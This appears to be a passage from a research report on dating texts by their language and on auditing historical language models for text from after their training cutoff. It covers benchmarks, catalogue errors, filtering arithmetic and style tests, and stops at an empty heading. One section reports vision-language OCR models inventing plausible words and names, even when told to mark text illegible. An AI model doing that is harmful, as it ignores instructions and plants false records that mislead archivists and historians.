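The best-known comparison of text-dating programs comes from SemEval, a series of contests in which research teams test language software on the same data. For the 2015 contest, Popescu and Strapparava collected newspaper snippets from 1700 to 2010, each about ten to a couple of hundred words long. In the harder of the two dating tasks, the snippets mention no famous people or events, so programs have to rely on wording and everyday detail. One snippet advertises white blankets at 69 cents a pair. The teams had 5,436 of these snippets for training and 1,041 for testing. For each snippet, their programs had to choose among intervals of 6, 12 or 20 years.

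*UCD* (2015) describes the most accurate program on this task, which learned from sequences of letters, words and grammatical structures. It chose the right 6-year interval for 46.3% of snippets, the right 12-year interval for 47.2% and the right 20-year interval for 54.2%. Letter sequences were the most useful evidence, presumably because they pick up old spellings such as "to-morrow".

The official scores look better than this because they give partial credit for near misses. UCD scored 0.91 out of 1 with 20-year intervals. It was exactly right 54.2% of the time, so its wrong answers must have lost about 0.2 points each on average, which is the penalty for being three intervals out. When it missed, it was often wrong by something like 60 years. AMBRA scored 0.868 with only 29.2% exact answers, and random guessing scored 0.524 with no exact answers.

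In the easier task, whose snippets mention famous people and events, one team's program chose the right two-year interval 91% of the time by searching the web for the snippets and copying the dates of the pages it found. An auditor could reasonably use this method to date a particular document, but the result doesn't show that a program can date text by its language.

It is hard to date a text to within a year or a decade from its language alone. Zampieri and colleagues cite a French program that dated newspaper excerpts published between 1801 and 1944, each 300 to 500 words and punctuation marks long. It found the right year for 14% of them and the right decade for 42%. Kumar and colleagues built a program that dated short stories published between 1798 and 2008 with a median error of 19 years and a mean error of 22.9. Always guessing a year near the middle of that range would have given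 a mean error of 37 years.

General-purpose language models can also date text if a user simply asks them to. Raihan and Zampieri (2026), in *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models*, tested seven models on three collections: Portuguese books in five classes of a century each, British books from 1710 to 1920 in three classes of 70 years, and the SemEval snippets in about four broad periods. They compared the models with a support vector machine, an older kind of program that learns how strongly each word points to each period. Their measure, macro-F1, is high only if a program both catches most texts from each period and rarely puts other texts there. Here is how OpenAI's GPT-4o did after seeing five dated examples:

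| Collection | Program | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese books | Support vector machine | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| British books | Support vector machine | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| SemEval snippets | Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o clearly beat the older support vector machine on 100-token passages, but the support vector machine beat every language model in the study on ten-token English passages. Small open-weight models dated text poorly when Raihan and Zampieri gave them only instructions and examples, scoring about 0.5 at best on 100 tokens. After fine-tuning, they scored between 0.61 and 0.78, about the same as the support vector machine. All the models are from around 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

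These scores don't measure how large the errors are in years. With 70-year classes, a program could be marked wrong for dating a text from 1781 one year too early, while a correct answer only narrows the date to a 70-year period. Raihan and Zampieri acknowledge that the models may also have recognised some of the books. One of their sample prompts contains the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, which a model trained on text about Jane Austen can date without using evidence from the passage's language.

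### Predicting words and dates together

Most of the dating programs above learn either how probable words are in each period or how to choose a period from the words. TLM-1 learns to predict words and dates together. It also corrects for bias in the model and in the query.

Such corrections matter because a model trained mostly on recent text will tend to give recent dates to everything, and the wording of a request for a date can push the answer one way or the other. Bayes' rule suggests a general way to remove both effects. Let $q$ be the request and $t$ a period. Dividing the probability that the model gives to $t$ after reading the text by the probability it gives to $t$ from the request alone leaves the evidence that the text itself supplies:

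$$\text{evidence for }t\;\propto\;\frac{P(t\mid \text{text},q)}{P(t\mid q)}$$

Suppose a model gives a passage a 60% chance of being from the 1990s and a 40% chance of being from the 1900s, but gives 90% and 10% when shown no passage. The text has raised the probability of the 1900s by a factor of four and lowered that of the 1990s by a third, so the evidence favours the 1900s by 6 to 1. An auditor can multiply these odds by prior odds that suit the collection, as in the ten-word example. The correction is only approximate, because a model's response to an empty request may have little to do with how it treats real passages.

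### What misleads a dater

The most serious problem is that the topic of a text can stand in for its date. If $s$ is a subject, such as farming or radio, then a word's frequency in a period is

$$P(w\mid p)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid p)\,P(w\mid s,p)$$

A word can become more common because people write more about its subject, or because they choose it more often when they write about that subject. Only the second is a change in language, but a word-frequency model records just the total. In the ten-word example, "wireless" favoured the later period by 8 to 1. Suppose that people who wrote about radio used the word equally often in both periods, but newspapers ran more articles on radio in the later one. If we compared only articles about radio, "wireless" would favour neither period. The other three words would favour the earlier period by 2 to 1, so the model would pick the earlier period instead.

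Kumar and colleagues showed how well a program can date texts by topic alone. They trained their program on Wikipedia biographies, all written within about a decade, so it had no examples of older English and could learn only which words go with people who lived at a given time. They also removed dates and numbers. The program still dated short stories to within 19 years half the time, presumably because most authors write about the world around them. However, it would probably misdate a modern novel about the 1850s to that decade.

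The program also made some large errors. Wikipedia's pages for several years between 150 and 250 CE are short lists of events involving Rome, Greece and China's Han dynasty. The program dated them to the second century BCE because those names make up a larger share of the words in biographies from that time.

News daters depend on topic as well. The basic method in Kanhabua and Nørvåg's tests was as good at finding the right week as the right year, probably because different outlets cover the same stories in the same week. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, have a similar weakness. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found a direction in them along which dated texts, including speeches, lined up in roughly chronological order. But it attributed that order to shifts in subject and the course of events in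 the period, and found no general time axis that would work for other periods.

Uneven training data biases date estimates toward the periods with the most text. Belinkov and colleagues found that their program wrongly assigned many Arabic books to two centuries well represented in the training data, most likely because more text had produced better models for those centuries. The SemEval data have a similar imbalance, with 1,343 snippets from 1700 to 1725 but only 200 to 400 from each quarter-century after 1750. A classifier also can only choose a period it was trained on. NeuralDater's Associated Press version has no class for 2015, so it would assign an article from that year to an earlier year.

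Scanning errors can look like old language. Popescu and Strapparava had trouble getting usable text from the early eighteenth century because the software that converts page images into text was not designed for printing of that age. For example, it often mistakes the long *s* for an *f*. A program that learns from letter sequences may then treat "fuch" for "such" as a sign of an early date, and would tend to date a clean modern edition of the same book too late.

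Some documents have no single date. Belinkov and colleagues' program ranked the ninth century first and the fifteenth second for one Arabic text, which turned out to be a rearranged ninth-century work with a fifteenth-century commentary. When a program's top two choices are far apart, an auditor should consider whether the document contains text from both periods. Dating each chapter or page separately can help, but it gives the program less text to work from, and even GPT-4o was unreliable on passages of ten tokens.

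A dater's accuracy on one kind of text doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another. Using single words, Zampieri and colleagues identified the correct century for 99.8% of their passages of mixed sentences, but only 72.5% of ordinary excerpts, for which they also had much less training text. NeuralDater can often find the exact year of a news agency report because such reports are full of recent names and events, but it would probably be less accurate on sermons or recipes. An auditor who needs to date cookery books should first test the program on cookery books of known date whose authors are not in its training data.

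## How later text gets into a dated training corpus

The developers of a historical model usually start from the dates in library catalogues, because searching a catalogue takes much less computation than running a dater over billions of words. They then try to remove any later text that the search included. Some remains after both steps, and developers can introduce more when they use a modern model to help turn the text predictor into a chatbot.

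### Errors in library catalogues

Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from one collection, roughly a million Harvard Library volumes that Google scanned. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) prepared the collection for release and report in *Institutional Books 1.0* that only 67.81% of its 1,075,899 catalogue records had a valid date. The other records had no date, had a placeholder such as "18uu" for an unknown year in the 1800s, or described a journal or other serial, for which the catalogue tends to give the years the whole series ran.

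A wrong date does more harm than a missing one, since a developer can drop undated documents. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Constantin (2026) describes doing this for a small hobby model with a cutoff of 1900. Dropping undated documents can remove much of a corpus. Constantin tried to date every book in Project Gutenberg, a free library of transcribed books, but was certain of the year for only 5,300. *Filling the Temporal Void* describes a less cautious approach, in which language models estimated the years of Gutenberg's books from web pages, Wikipedia, a library database and the books themselves. This produced a collection of 53,774 dated books, but a developer with a strict cutoff would need to know how often the estimates are wrong.

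Wrong dates can look plausible. According to *Anatomy of Scientific Evolution* (2014), Google's database of phrases in digitised books sometimes gave books of unknown date the year 1899 or 1905, so a developer with a 1913 cutoff would have accepted them all. For the Polish corpus behind the Wieszcz-XIX models, Kocur checked 3,978 documents that had reached the Internet Archive, a large digital library, from outside the Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans of modern editions still in copyright, taken from lending collections, and none had been flagged by date.

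A correct date for a work can also be too early for the text in the corpus, which may be a later translation. Kocur filtered the corpus's other source, a library of transcribed literature, by the literary epoch that the library assigns to each work. The epoch doesn't show when a work was translated. After training the models, Kocur read the library's records for the 2,714 documents that had passed and found 90 that were certainly too late, including 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. The epoch filter and a few manual exclusions had removed 277 documents, so they caught at most about three quarters of the later documents now known from that library.

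### Two leaks traced to their volumes

TypewriterLM has a cutoff of 1913, but when Luo and colleagues asked for the founding date of the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia, it answered November 27, 1918. They searched the training text and found a passage about the new republic in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The passage gives the date as October 18, 1918, so it could explain the year in the model's answer but not the month or day. Luo and colleagues call it only a "potential source", and the model may have learned the year from other volumes.

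The second leak comes from the first version of the model. Luo and colleagues gave it the description "Civil Rights Act abolishes segregation in the USA" and asked for an explanation and a year, and it correctly answered 1964. The potential source this time was a passage in a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The passage lists the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and a fair housing law. If that law is the Fair Housing Act of 1968, the dating rule puts the volume at least 55 years after the cutoff. The second version of the model did not exactly reproduce the answer.

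Both volumes got in because the filter for TypewriterLM compared the first date in a catalogue record with 1913, whatever kind of date it was. In the standard catalogue format, described in the Library of Congress' *008* (2026), a one-letter code shows what kind of date a record contains. For an ordinary book, the first date is the year of printing, but for a serial it can be the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s therefore passed as a document from 1789. Cargnelutti and colleagues had excluded serials from their own count of dates because of this ambiguity.

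Copyright would have kept out most other books from the 1960s, since the Harvard release contains only volumes its makers believe are in the public domain. But American law gives no copyright to works of the federal government, so even a recent government serial can be in the public domain. This probably explains why both traced leaks came from government publications.

A developer could use the one-letter code to find the serials and then date each volume from its title page or its language. Dropping every serial would be simpler, but it would remove many journals and official reports from the training data. Serials are less of a problem when a library catalogues each issue separately. Periodical issues make up 94.2% of the Internet Archive documents in Kocur's corpus. When a document's identifier contains a year, that year matches the catalogue year 98.6% of the time.

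Luo and colleagues also found a leak they have not traced. One version of TypewriterLM generated the claim that a conference in Washington had established the International Labour Organization in 1919. The leak could have come from another serial or by a different route.

### Later text inside older books

Levine and colleagues list editorial introductions and footnotes among the ways later text can enter a corpus. Such additions may be short but can contain a lot of hindsight. The introduction to a reprinted novel might explain how the author died, which of the author's predictions came true and what later critics thought.

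Libraries and scanning projects add their own text to old documents. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library", along with mottoes, catalogue numbers, donors' notes, web addresses and leftover web-page code. They also removed publishers' addresses and prices from title pages, and editors' credits from court records. They report that an earlier historical model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". The phrase disproves a claim that all the training text is old, but a model learns almost nothing about later events from it.

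Cleaning can also destroy evidence that an auditor needs. The publisher's line on a title page may be the only sign that a copy of an old book is a later reprint with a new introduction. Kocur's cleaning program dropped lines in which too few words were alphabetic, mainly to remove badly scanned text. The dropped lines made up 9.9% of all lines but contained 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029. Many of these numbers were probably prices or table entries, but some may have been dates. The audit searched only the remaining lines for later dates. An auditor should therefore try to get the uncleaned text.

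### Scanning software that invents text

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of talkie's training text had to come from physical pages. Developers usually convert scanned pages into text with optical character recognition (OCR). Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventional OCR output reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning of the OCR text raised this to 70%.

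Transcribing scanned pages with a vision-language model can introduce later text into a dated corpus. These models are useful because they can use their knowledge of language to work out unclear words, but they have usually learned from modern text. Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts, so transcription can add later information even to a correctly dated page from 1925. Levine's team is building its own "vintage" OCR system instead.

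Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, examined this kind of error in 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship (1973–1985). On the median page, the best vision-language model got 1.72% of characters wrong, compared with 5.74% for the best conventional program. But vision-language models also added names to lists of people and replaced some people and countries with others, usually where the page was clearly legible. When a patch of a page contained no readable text, most of them invented plausible words, even when told to mark such text as illegible. Different models invented different words for the same patch, so a developer could catch some inventions by comparing transcriptions from two models.

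The usual measure of OCR quality can hide these errors because it counts wrong characters regardless of what they mean. If the software changes "1914" to "1941" on a page of 2,000 characters, the error rate is only 0.1%, but the page now refers to a year after talkie's cutoff. Another page of the same length could have 100 garbled letters, an error rate of 5%, and contain no later information.

Vision-language models also alter the spelling evidence that some daters use. The models that Gardella and colleagues tested corrected some of the original typists' mistakes and left others. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) reports the opposite error, with models often inserting obsolete characters and mixing the spelling of different periods. Such changes would be hard to correct for afterwards. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) found that a vision-language model substituted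 plausible words only in some places, so its errors did not shift uniformly.

### What talkie's filter missed

Levine and colleagues built a filter for talkie's corpus to find later text that the catalogue dates had not revealed. It assessed each document as a whole by its n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words). Schmidt had similarly used two-word phrases to look for anachronisms in *Downton Abbey*.

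The filter let through enough text for talkie to learn about Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. Levine and colleagues attribute the Roosevelt answer to the model with 13 billion weights in their caption, but to an earlier version with 7 billion in their text. Either way, they report that the larger model has knowledge of some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In one run by Luo and colleagues, the larger model also gave 1933 as the year the New Deal began.

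The Roosevelt answer wrongly dates both the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935. Congress passed both in 1933. The errors may mean that talkie's training text included only a few passages about these acts, though models also garble facts that their training text covers well.

The filter may have missed some of this text because the relevant phrases are older than the events. Newspapers wrote about "President Roosevelt" from 1901 to 1909, when Theodore Roosevelt held the office, and card players could ask for a "new deal" long before 1933. Kocur found similar cases in Polish. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, and agitators used the Polish phrase for "Polish People's Republic" between 1905 and 1907, decades before the communist state of that name. Kocur removed such terms from the list of warning signs after reading them in context.

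Judging a whole document at once also makes short additions hard to detect. Suppose a program adds up evidence word by word, as in the ten-word example, for a 100,000-word book that includes a modern introduction of 1,000 words. If each word of the introduction adds 0.5 on average towards a late date, the introduction contributes 500. If each of the other 99,000 words subtracts just 0.05 on average, they contribute −4,950, and the program classifies the whole book as old with high confidence. Scoring the introduction separately would correctly identify it as modern.

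Kocur's filter excluded any document containing words such as "Hitler" or "Gestapo". It excluded a document with a weaker sign, such as a web address, only if the spelling also looked late. For mentions of later years, it required at least two mentions and enough late spellings. These rules and the provenance checks together removed 3,733 of 298,102 documents, including 418 duplicates.

Some of the text that looked too recent was correctly dated. A document from 1908 described a loan with repayments until 1968, and a comic story from 1905 was set in 1953. An encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because OCR software had misread 1289.

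The rule removed every document containing "Hitler", so the drop from 331 such documents to zero shows that the rule ran correctly, but not how much later text remains. Kocur learned more by reading documents that had narrowly passed the rules, and found a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920.

### The arithmetic of filtering

Let $N$ be the number of documents in a corpus and $m$ the share that are misdated and really come from after the cutoff. If a filter catches a share $c$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good documents, then

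$$\text{leaks left} = Nm(1-c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{good documents lost} = N(1-m)f$$

Suppose that 10,000 documents in a corpus of a million are misdated, and that a filter removes 95% of them along with 1% of the correctly dated documents. It removes 9,500 misdated documents and leaves 500. It also removes 9,900 of the 990,000 correctly dated documents, so slightly more than half of the documents it removes were correctly dated.

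The share of misdated documents has fallen from 1% to about 0.05%. That may be good enough for a historian who wants a model with mostly period views, but not for someone testing whether talkie can invent the helicopter. In a corpus of a million volumes, 0.05% is 500 volumes. Volumes in the Harvard collection average about 230,000 tokens, so those 500 would contain about 115 million tokens of later text. To leave only one misdated volume on average, the filter would have to catch 99.99% of the 10,000 that were misdated at the start.

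A second filter that also caught 95% would leave 25 documents if its errors were unrelated to the first filter's. In practice the errors would overlap, because a later book with few modern words or dates can get past both filters.

Checking the filter's decisions by hand is easier for the documents it removed than for those it kept. A person who spent two minutes on each of the 19,400 flagged documents would need about 650 hours, and could restore most of those removed by mistake. But the 500 leaks the filter missed are among the 980,600 documents it passed, and a random sample of 1,000 of these would contain no leak about 60% of the time.

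How often a flag is right also depends on how common misdated documents are. If only 100 of the million documents were misdated, the same filter would catch 95 of them and discard 9,999 correctly dated ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents would be misdated.

Losing a random 1% of the good documents does little harm, but the losses are probably not random. A filter for modern language and later dates is more likely to flag forecasts, stories set in the future and early writing about new technology. A developer who wants to test whether a historical model can anticipate later inventions has particular reason to keep such documents.

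### Post-training with modern models

A developer who has removed all later text from pretraining can still introduce it during post-training. In instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from examples of instructions and suitable responses, developers commonly get these examples from modern models, whose responses can contain modern facts, phrasing and opinions. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), a survey for finance researchers, therefore covers models that respect the cutoff in instruction tuning as well as in pretraining.

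Levine and colleagues tried to limit this in talkie. They first made training examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Next, they had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's responses to various tasks, and trained talkie towards the ones Claude rated higher. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

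A judge that only chooses between talkie's responses can change talkie's style and make it more likely to state a later fact that it has already learned, but cannot supply a fact that none of the responses contains. After this stage, the 7-billion-weight version talked in listicles, the numbered lists common on modern websites. The final conversations pose a more direct risk because Claude wrote one side of them and could have mentioned something modern. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern model makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and hope to use their own historical models as judges.

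Luo and colleagues set a much stricter rule for TypewriterLM, which they call lexical grounding. Each training response must come from a particular passage written before 1913. If $V(p)$ is the set of words in the passage $p$, and $A$ is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", then a response $y$ is acceptable only if

$$w \in V(p) \cup A \quad \text{for every word } w \text{ in } y$$

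Any number in the response must appear in the passage. For example, if the passage were "The engine draws six carriages at thirty miles an hour", a response could say "The engine draws carriages" but not "The locomotive draws carriages" or "The engine draws seven carriages". A program discards any response that breaks the rule, with small allowances for word endings, hyphens and scanning errors.

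The rule covers only the responses. Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for later knowledge. Luo and colleagues then trained their own pre-1913 model on these examples to write instructions for a larger set of 287,860 examples. A language model also scored the examples in both sets, so modern judgments affected which ones Luo and colleagues kept.

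Even in the responses, the rule can let modern information through. It depends on the passage being dated correctly. If the passage came from the misfiled House journal, a response about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 would satisfy the rule. Old words can also express new facts. A passage containing "man", "walked" and "moon" would allow the sentence "A man walked on the moon". The rule also cannot remove anything the model learned in pretraining. The untraced answer about the International Labour Organization came from the version tuned on the larger set, but the fact may already have been in the base model.

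Luo and colleagues' tests show no clear sign that this tuning added later facts. The researchers asked each model about 1,168 events from after the cutoff and marked the answers loosely. The base model showed some knowledge of 0.4% of the events, and the two tuned versions showed some knowledge of 0.6% and 0.3%, a difference of a few answers. The test was not designed to detect modern attitudes, which could enter through Claude's instructions or the choice of examples.

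The rule may have made TypewriterLM a somewhat worse assistant. On 376 prompts suitable for a historical model, its two tuned versions won 46.5% and 42.0% of comparisons with GPT-1900. GPT-1900 is less than half TypewriterLM's size, and its developer tuned it on unrestricted responses from modern models. But the judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a modern model and may have favored GPT-1900's more modern way of answering.

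## Dating the text a model writes

An auditor who cannot see a model's corpus or its tuning examples can still have the model write text and then date it. If a model with a 1913 cutoff writes prose that looks like it was written in 1980, later text has probably influenced it at some stage. But text daters are often wrong by decades, so the auditor has to run the same dater on genuine prose from the period. An estimate of 1935 for the model's writing is weak evidence of later influence if real books from 1913 also tend to be dated to 1935.

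### Continuing a book from 1913

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, made this comparison for the years 1905 to 1914. Their dater was RoBERTa, a language model that they fine-tuned on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to predict the year of publication. They then had other models, including GPT-4o and GPT-1914, continue passages from books of the period. They told GPT-4o the year of the book and asked it to write at least 200 more words in the same style. GPT-1914 is a small model that they had trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914, excluding the test books.

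For each model, they compared the spread of estimated dates with the spread for genuine passages. Let $P(t)$ be the share of genuine passages that the dater assigns to year $t$, $Q(t)$ the share of the model's continuations, and $M(t)$ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_t P(t)\log_2\frac{P(t)}{M(t)}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_t Q(t)\log_2\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}$$

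With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when the two spreads are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

| Model | Divergence from genuine text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown one passage | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, shown twenty passages | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on the period | 0.002 |

The estimated dates for GPT-4o's text peaked in the twenty-first century, and showing the model more examples did not help. Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on about 2,000 passages from the period, each paired with its real continuation, the modern GPT-4o-mini matched genuine prose as closely as GPT-1914 did.

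A model with modern knowledge can pass a style test. GPT-4o-mini had learned about two world wars and the internet in pretraining, and fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of Edwardian prose is unlikely to have removed that knowledge. A low divergence is therefore almost no evidence that a model lacks later knowledge. A high divergence is stronger evidence, at least against a developer's claim to have used no modern text at any stage.

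Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that this test is not very sensitive. RoBERTa learned only to predict dates, probably from coarse features of style, and could miss a modern idea in a passage that sounds old. Comparing whole distributions also hides rare failures. If 99% of a model's passages had the same distribution of dates as genuine ones, and the other 1% fell in decades where no genuine passage does, the divergence would be only 0.005, lower than GPT-1914's. But if that 1% described the United Nations, it would prove a leak. An auditor should therefore also read the passages with the latest estimated dates.

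### What human readers notice

To see whether people would catch what the dater missed, Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages from 1905 to 1914 on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, then part of Germany. Another covered beriberi, a nutritional deficiency that writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. A third described sunrise on the moon in rich colours, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and put it to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and versions of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on the other passages.

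In the first test, three experts each read 120 answers and decided whether somebody in 1914 could plausibly have written them. They agreed 79.4% of the time. But "plausible" was twice as common a verdict as "not plausible", so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the readers agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance, given how often each verdict occurred. Kappa was 0.554, which implies that the readers would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance.

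The experts found the task hard. They often had to look up what people knew in 1914, and they found attitudes harder to judge than facts because nobody could say exactly how ethnocentric a writer of the time should sound. They accepted 48% of answers from GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned models. They did not rate any genuine passages, so it is unclear how good 80% is.

The second test fixed this by showing new experts four answers to each question, three from models and one from the period, and asking them to pick the genuine one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Guessing would have given 25% for each. Readers comparing the answers side by side could therefore see a difference that the dater had not detected. The comparison isn't quite fair to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning in this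 test used only about 200 passages, a tenth as many as for the model that passed the dater's test.

Readers do worse when they have nothing to compare a passage with. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) describe a model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875. They gave two English scholars 20 unlabelled paragraphs, half of them Victorian and half by the model, and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. The scholars answered "machine" in nine of their 20 judgments on the Victorian paragraphs. One rejected a passage by Anthony Trollope as "bad writing mimicking a known cadence". The other rejected a passage by Charles Dickens because it contained "brick-and-mortar", a phrase that the scholar associated with Amazon in the 1990s but that people already used in the nineteenth century.

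The scholar who rejected Dickens accepted a generated paragraph about life in a country parish because it was "boring as hell", even though it contained stray asterisks that the model had probably copied from badly scanned pages. The other scholar identified all ten generated paragraphs but also rejected four or five real ones, so only about 70% of the paragraphs this scholar labeled "machine" were generated.

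Two readers and 20 paragraphs are too few to establish a precise error rate, and these scholars were looking for machine writing in general, not for late writing. But an auditor could easily make a mistake like the one about Dickens. A phrase that sounds modern is worth looking up in dated texts, as Schmidt did for *Downton Abbey*, before anyone calls it a leak.

### Ranking a model's writing against genuine passages

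Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, combine a better dater with a fairer comparison. They wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question tells the model what sort of text to imitate, such as an American encyclopedia from 1897. Their dater learned from passages in every decade from the 1700s to the 2020s, so it can recognise a model that overdoes the old style as well as one that sounds modern. Its typical error on texts from the benchmark's century is about 17 years, and the scoring allows for this in four steps:

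1. Subtract the year that the model was asked to imitate from the dater's estimate. If an answer meant for 1880 gets an estimate of 1907, the error is +27 years.
2. Collect genuine passages of similar length published within ten years of the target, and calculate the same error for each.
3. Find the answer's percentile among them. If +27 is higher than the error for 85% of the genuine passages, the answer is at the 85th percentile.
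4. Repeat this for all the model's answers, and measure how far their percentiles are from an even spread.

If a model's answers were indistinguishable from genuine prose, a tenth of them would fall in each tenth of the genuine passages, ranked by estimated date. A single answer at the 85th percentile is unremarkable, but a model with half its answers above that level is writing text that dates too late. The comparison needs passages of the same length because short ones are harder to date.

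Let $W$ be the distance between the model's percentiles, written as fractions from 0 to 1, and an even spread. Genuine passages also differ from an even spread by chance, by an average of $W_0$ in a sample of the same size. The score is

$$\text{date fidelity}=100\left(1-\frac{\max(0,\,W-W_0)}{0.5-W_0}\right)$$

If every answer looked later than every genuine passage, $W$ would be 0.5 and the score 0. A model whose answers were all at the 50th percentile would have a $W$ of 0.25 and score only about 50, because real writers vary much more.

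The table gives the results for some of the models and the average error in years, where a positive number means too late. Early and late errors partly cancel in this average. The last column comes from a second program, which estimates whether a person or a language model wrote the text.

| Model | Date fidelity | Average error (years) | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
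| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.8 | 6.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |
| talkie, base | 54.4 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| talkie, post-trained | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 |

In the 2025 experiment, only fine-tuning could make a modern model write in period style, but now a prompt is enough. GPT-6 Astra, a modern OpenAI model with no special tuning, scored higher than talkie on date fidelity, so someone who used that score to decide which of the two lacked modern knowledge would choose the wrong one.

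Modern models can also imitate ignorance. In one question, a model is asked for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the standpoint of a 1924 radio textbook. These antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the correct answer is "insufficient information". GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on the group of questions that mixes this kind with ordinary questions of fact and inference.

The lower score for talkie is not evidence of a leak either. Talkie is scored on matching the style of a particular year, and its corpus probably contains more text from the later decades. It loses points if it writes like 1915 when asked for 1885, even though 1915 is well before its cutoff. To test the cutoff, an auditor should instead compare the model's writing with genuine prose from the last few years before the cutoff, and check whether its writing receives late date estimates more often than the genuine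 prose does.

The authenticity scores suggest that nearly all the models, historical or not, share a recognisable machine style. *Chronologic* advises against giving this measure much weight because fine-tuning improves it easily. GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on only 340 examples from the period.

Modern models' imitations of older writing are still recognizable mostly because they exaggerate. In their versions of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real ones would not, and women become excessively pious. Other differences are too slight for most readers to notice. Asked what makes blood flow, a modern model called the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver", while a medical textbook from 1888 called the ventricular stroke the "real cause". All these words existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960 and, unlike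 "real cause", leaves room for other causes.

Language models may be better than people at spotting such imitations. Six human readers who compared pairs of model answers for *Chronologic* agreed only two thirds of the time. In an informal trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read four sentences about sleeves and correctly picked out the two that did not come from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. A language model had written one of those two, and Claude noted that this sentence named no fabric or type of sleeve, whereas a real fashion writer would have named both.

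### Modern style without later facts

A historical model can also fail a style test without having any knowledge from after its cutoff. For example, a dater could give talkie's listicles a late date even if talkie's pretraining corpus contained no later text.

Post-training can also make a model seem too old. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when talkie was asked 100 times what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. In one reply, talkie named James Buchanan as the current president and Abraham Lincoln as his likely successor. The post attributes talkie's conversational manner to the books used in post-training, which include an etiquette manual from 1859. Yet Levine and colleagues report that the same model has some knowledge of the Second World War. The year a model presents as current is therefore a poor guide to what its training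 data contains.

An auditor with both the base model and the post-trained version can work out where modern style came from. If the base model's continuations match period prose and only the post-trained version sounds modern, the style probably entered during post-training. The wording of the request also affects the style. When *Res Obscura* asked talkie for poems, modern phrasing produced verse closer to the 1920s, and eighteenth-century phrasing produced more traditional rhymes. Questions in the English of 2026 may therefore get later-sounding answers than a prompt that supplies the opening of an old book.

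Style affects how well models perform even on subjects that have hardly changed. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short text, and kept only questions about fairly timeless activities such as cooking and fishing. This filtering did not significantly change most models' scores. They then had Claude rewrite the questions in the prose of around 1800, so that "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, Talkie's did not change significantly, and the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. An auditor could use paired questions like these to see which style a model handles better, but not which facts it knows.

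### Old words with new meanings

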